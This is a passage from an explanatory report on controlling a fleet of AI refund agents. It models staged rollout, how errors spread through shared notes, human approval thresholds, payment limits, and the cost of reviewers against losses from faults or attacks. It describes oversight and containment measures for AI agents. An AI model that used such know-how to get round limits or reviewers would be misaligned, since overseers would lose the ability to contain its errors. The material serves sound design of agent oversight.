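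IMDA suggests limiting the users, tools and connected systems in early stages. The refund firm should also limit volume, because some faults appear only when many agents work at once. The table assumes that each stage lasts ten working days, that one refund in 10,000 triggers a rare fault, and that all agents read the same notes. It also assumes that an error one agent writes in those notes has a 3% chance of misleading each of the others.

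| Agents | Refunds a day | Approvals in the busiest hour | Chance that the rare fault appears | Other agents misled by each error, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 4 | 26% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 15 | 70% | 0.6 |
| 80 | 4,800 | 60 | 99% | 2.4 |

A longer pilot with five agents would eventually reveal the rare fault, but not the other problems. Three reviewers sharing four requests an hour have time to read everything, so the pilot can't show what they would miss when busy. An error in the shared notes would soon die out among five agents, but could spread among 80. Five agents also couldn't overload the customer record system in normal work.

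The firm could therefore test the full fleet against copies of its systems while only five agents serve customers. It could then move to 20 agents and later to 80, as long as the results of the drills and weekly checks and the reviewers' error rates stay within their limits. A person with authority over the rollout should approve each step.

Changes to an agent can make earlier results obsolete. IMDA suggests a lighter review for small changes to an agent's instructions and a full review for a new model. After changing the model, the firm could go back to running 20 agents for a few days, since all 80 copies would share any new fault.

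### What caution costs

Following the low-risk-only advice would keep most of the time agents save in this plan, though critics can argue that it gives up much of their benefit. At six minutes each, clerks need 1,200 hours to handle 12,000 refunds. If agents prepare every refund and people approve each one, at 40 an hour, the work takes 300 hours. If people approve only refunds over 100 euros, the approvals take four reviewers a combined 32 hours. By this rough estimate, approving every refund saves 77% as much time as approving only the larger ones.

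Having a person approve every action would achieve much less for tasks that take almost as long to check as to do. It may also be less safe than it seems, because people who approve thousands of correct refunds a day tend to stop reading them. For this firm, requiring approval only for larger refunds and setting a strict limit on the rest seems better.

Reid and colleagues write that many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions they can't list. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until its possible actions can be listed, which also limits its uses. One alternative is to judge an agent more like an apprentice, by its record over time. But a firm can't hold an agent accountable for its mistakes as it can an employee, so a person must still be accountable for them.

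The agencies reply that organisations should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Their advice on staged access also lets organisations expand an agent's access over time. The refund firm can therefore treat 4,800 refunds a day as a starting limit, and raise it once the firm has shown that it can stop refunds faster.

Controls also add delay and cost, but some add very little. The payment limit cuts the worst loss from 3.6 million euros to 30,000, and its main drawback is that some customers wait longer or deal with a clerk. Short-lived credentials and automatic checks of the limits mostly take work only to set up.

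Human review is harder to justify by ordinary errors alone. At 4,800 refunds a day, two reviewers are enough, and at 30 euros an hour they cost 480 euros a day. If 1% of the 240 refunds over 100 euros are wrong, at an average of 200 euros each, even perfect reviewers would save only 480 euros a day, which is what they cost. They are mainly useful for limiting losses from a fault or an attack. If agents could pay refunds of up to 1,000 euros without approval, a fault or an attack could cost 300,000 euros in the same 15 minutes, instead of 30,000.
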